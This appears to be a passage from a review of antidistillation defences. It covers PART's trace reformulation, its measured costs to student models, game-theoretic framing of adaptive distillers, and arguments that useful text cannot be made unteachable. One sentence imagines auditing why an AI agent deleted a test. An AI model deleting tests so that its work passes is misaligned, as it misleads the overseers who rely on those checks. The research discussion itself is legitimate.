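Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, set out to keep more of the trace readable. Their method, PART, makes two changes:

1. It removes self-talk, such as "Hmm", "Wait" and "Let's see".
2. It moves each intermediate conclusion ahead of the reasoning that supports it.

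The argument for the first change starts from how strongly each token affects training. If the student gives probability p(a) to each possible token a, and the teacher wrote token y, the squared size of the training signal on the student's token scores is

Σₐ p(a)² + 1 − 2p(y)

With only two possible tokens, the squared norm of the loss gradient with respect to the student's logits is 0.005 if the student gave the teacher's token a probability of 95%, and about 1.8 if it gave that token 5%. Tokens to which the student gives a low probability therefore dominate its training. Ding and colleagues found that many of these tokens were self-talk, which tells a reader little about the problem. PART reduced self-talk words from 2.9% of the text to 0.4%.

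The second change puts a result before the steps that lead to it. A person can easily follow a trace that first states that the rectangles are 3 by 6 and 4 by 4 and then gives the factorisation. But a student model trained on that order has to predict the rectangles before it has done any of the algebra, so the easy steps come too late to help.

The table gives average scores across mathematics, programming and science tests for students trained on 17,000 traces.

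| Student | Original traces | PART | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 32.4% | 25.9% | 6.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math, 7 billion | 49.9% | 42.3% | 7.7 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 60.8% | 49.8% | 11.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 69.8% | 63.7% | 6.1 |

On AIME 2024, the largest student scored 46.9% when trained on PART's altered traces, down from 54.2% with the originals. With a larger collection of traces, the 7-billion-parameter student still lost 12.5 points on average, so collecting more of the altered text didn't make up for the changes. These losses are much smaller than those from trace rewriting, but Ding and colleagues tested much larger students and more varied tasks. A distiller could recover some of the loss by using a bigger student, since the 32-billion-parameter model did better on PART's traces than the 14-billion-parameter one did on the originals.

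A 1.5-billion-parameter model can do PART's rewriting, which adds only about 4% to the provider's computation. Ding and colleagues also collected 124 comparisons from 31 questionnaires, in which most readers found PART's traces about as informative as the originals and clearly more informative than summaries.

PART seems better suited to a customer who wants to understand a solution than to one who is investigating a failure. An auditor who wants to know why an agent deleted a test would want the trace to keep the word "Wait", which often marks the point where a model found a mistake or began to doubt a result. The auditor would also want events in their original order.

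Hartman and colleagues propose deleting only the sentences that most influence the rest of a trace, many of which plan the next step or check an earlier one. They tested whether a student learns to rely on the same sentences as its teacher by comparing the two models' rankings of sentence importance. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 afterwards. The student evidently learned something from the teacher about which sentences matter, although most of the agreement existed before distillation.

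### When the distiller adapts

All these methods compete with a distiller who can change tactics. Hartman and colleagues write the contest as

max over altered data D, min over training methods A, of the loss of A(D)

The provider chooses how to alter its output, within limits on how much the text may change, and the distiller then chooses whatever training method produces the best student from that text. For example, one defence might give students an error rate of 60% after ordinary fine-tuning but 20% after the best method available, while another gives 45% and 40%. The provider should choose the second defence because the distiller will use the best method, even though the first looks better in a standard experiment.

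In *The Distillation Game*, Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues (2026) assume from the outset that the student will respond to the defence. According to Hartman and colleagues, they treat the contest as a game against this adaptive student and derive from it a defence that uses a product of experts, which generally means multiplying the probabilities from several models and rescaling the result. Antidistillation sampling has a similar form, because it multiplies the teacher's probability by a power of p_worse / p_proxy, but it doesn't start from the assumption that the student will adapt.

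A student's score after one fixed kind of training is only a lower limit on what a distiller could achieve with the same text. In the retest of antidistillation sampling with Qwen, for example, adding reinforcement learning was enough to remove the apparent protection. Libon and colleagues (2026) found that a defence's success depends on how many requests the distiller can make, how much data it can collect and what the API returns.

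Ma and colleagues tested two adaptive students. One trained on paraphrased versions of the rewritten traces, and the other gave more weight to the most informative steps. Both did worse than a student that trained on the rewritten traces as they were. This is encouraging for the defence, but the paraphrasing software dated from 2021, and they thought it mostly damaged the structure of the reasoning further. The result is therefore weak evidence about how the defence would fare against a distiller with a modern language model.

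### Can useful text be made unteachable?

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that altering individual responses can ever prevent distillation. If the altered text contains the same information as the trace, they argue, a model should be able to rebuild an approximate trace from it. If it contains less, it is harder to learn from but also less useful to customers, such as a mathematician who receives a proof with steps missing. Zhang and colleagues add that a distiller can ignore altered reasoning and train on the answers.

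The argument is persuasive for text that customers read closely. If a customer can follow a solution well enough to explain it to a colleague, a capable language model can probably write an explanation of it too, and that explanation would be ordinary training text.

This argument is weaker when applied to what a distiller can do in practice, because text can contain information that is very hard to extract. About 20 bare answers are enough to determine the ten hidden positions in the parity problem, but a network may fail to find them even after millions of training steps. Rebuilding a trace also requires a capable model. When Zhang and colleagues used a weak model without summaries, training on the reconstructions made the Qwen student worse at MATH500. A distiller is most interested in problems that only the teacher can solve, and may have no other model that can fill in the missing steps.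 But for these problems, a complete written solution may be more useful than any trace, and the provider has to sell that solution unaltered.

A defence can also be worthwhile without being unbreakable. If PART lowers a student model's scores by six to 12 points and adds only 4% to the provider's computation, it compares well with a summary that gives customers much less information. But according to Javaheri and colleagues, every earlier study they knew of had tested defences only immediately after distillation. That includes the studies of trace rewriting and PART, so the losses they reported could shrink after reinforcement learning, as happened with the Qwen student, or grow, as happened with Llama.
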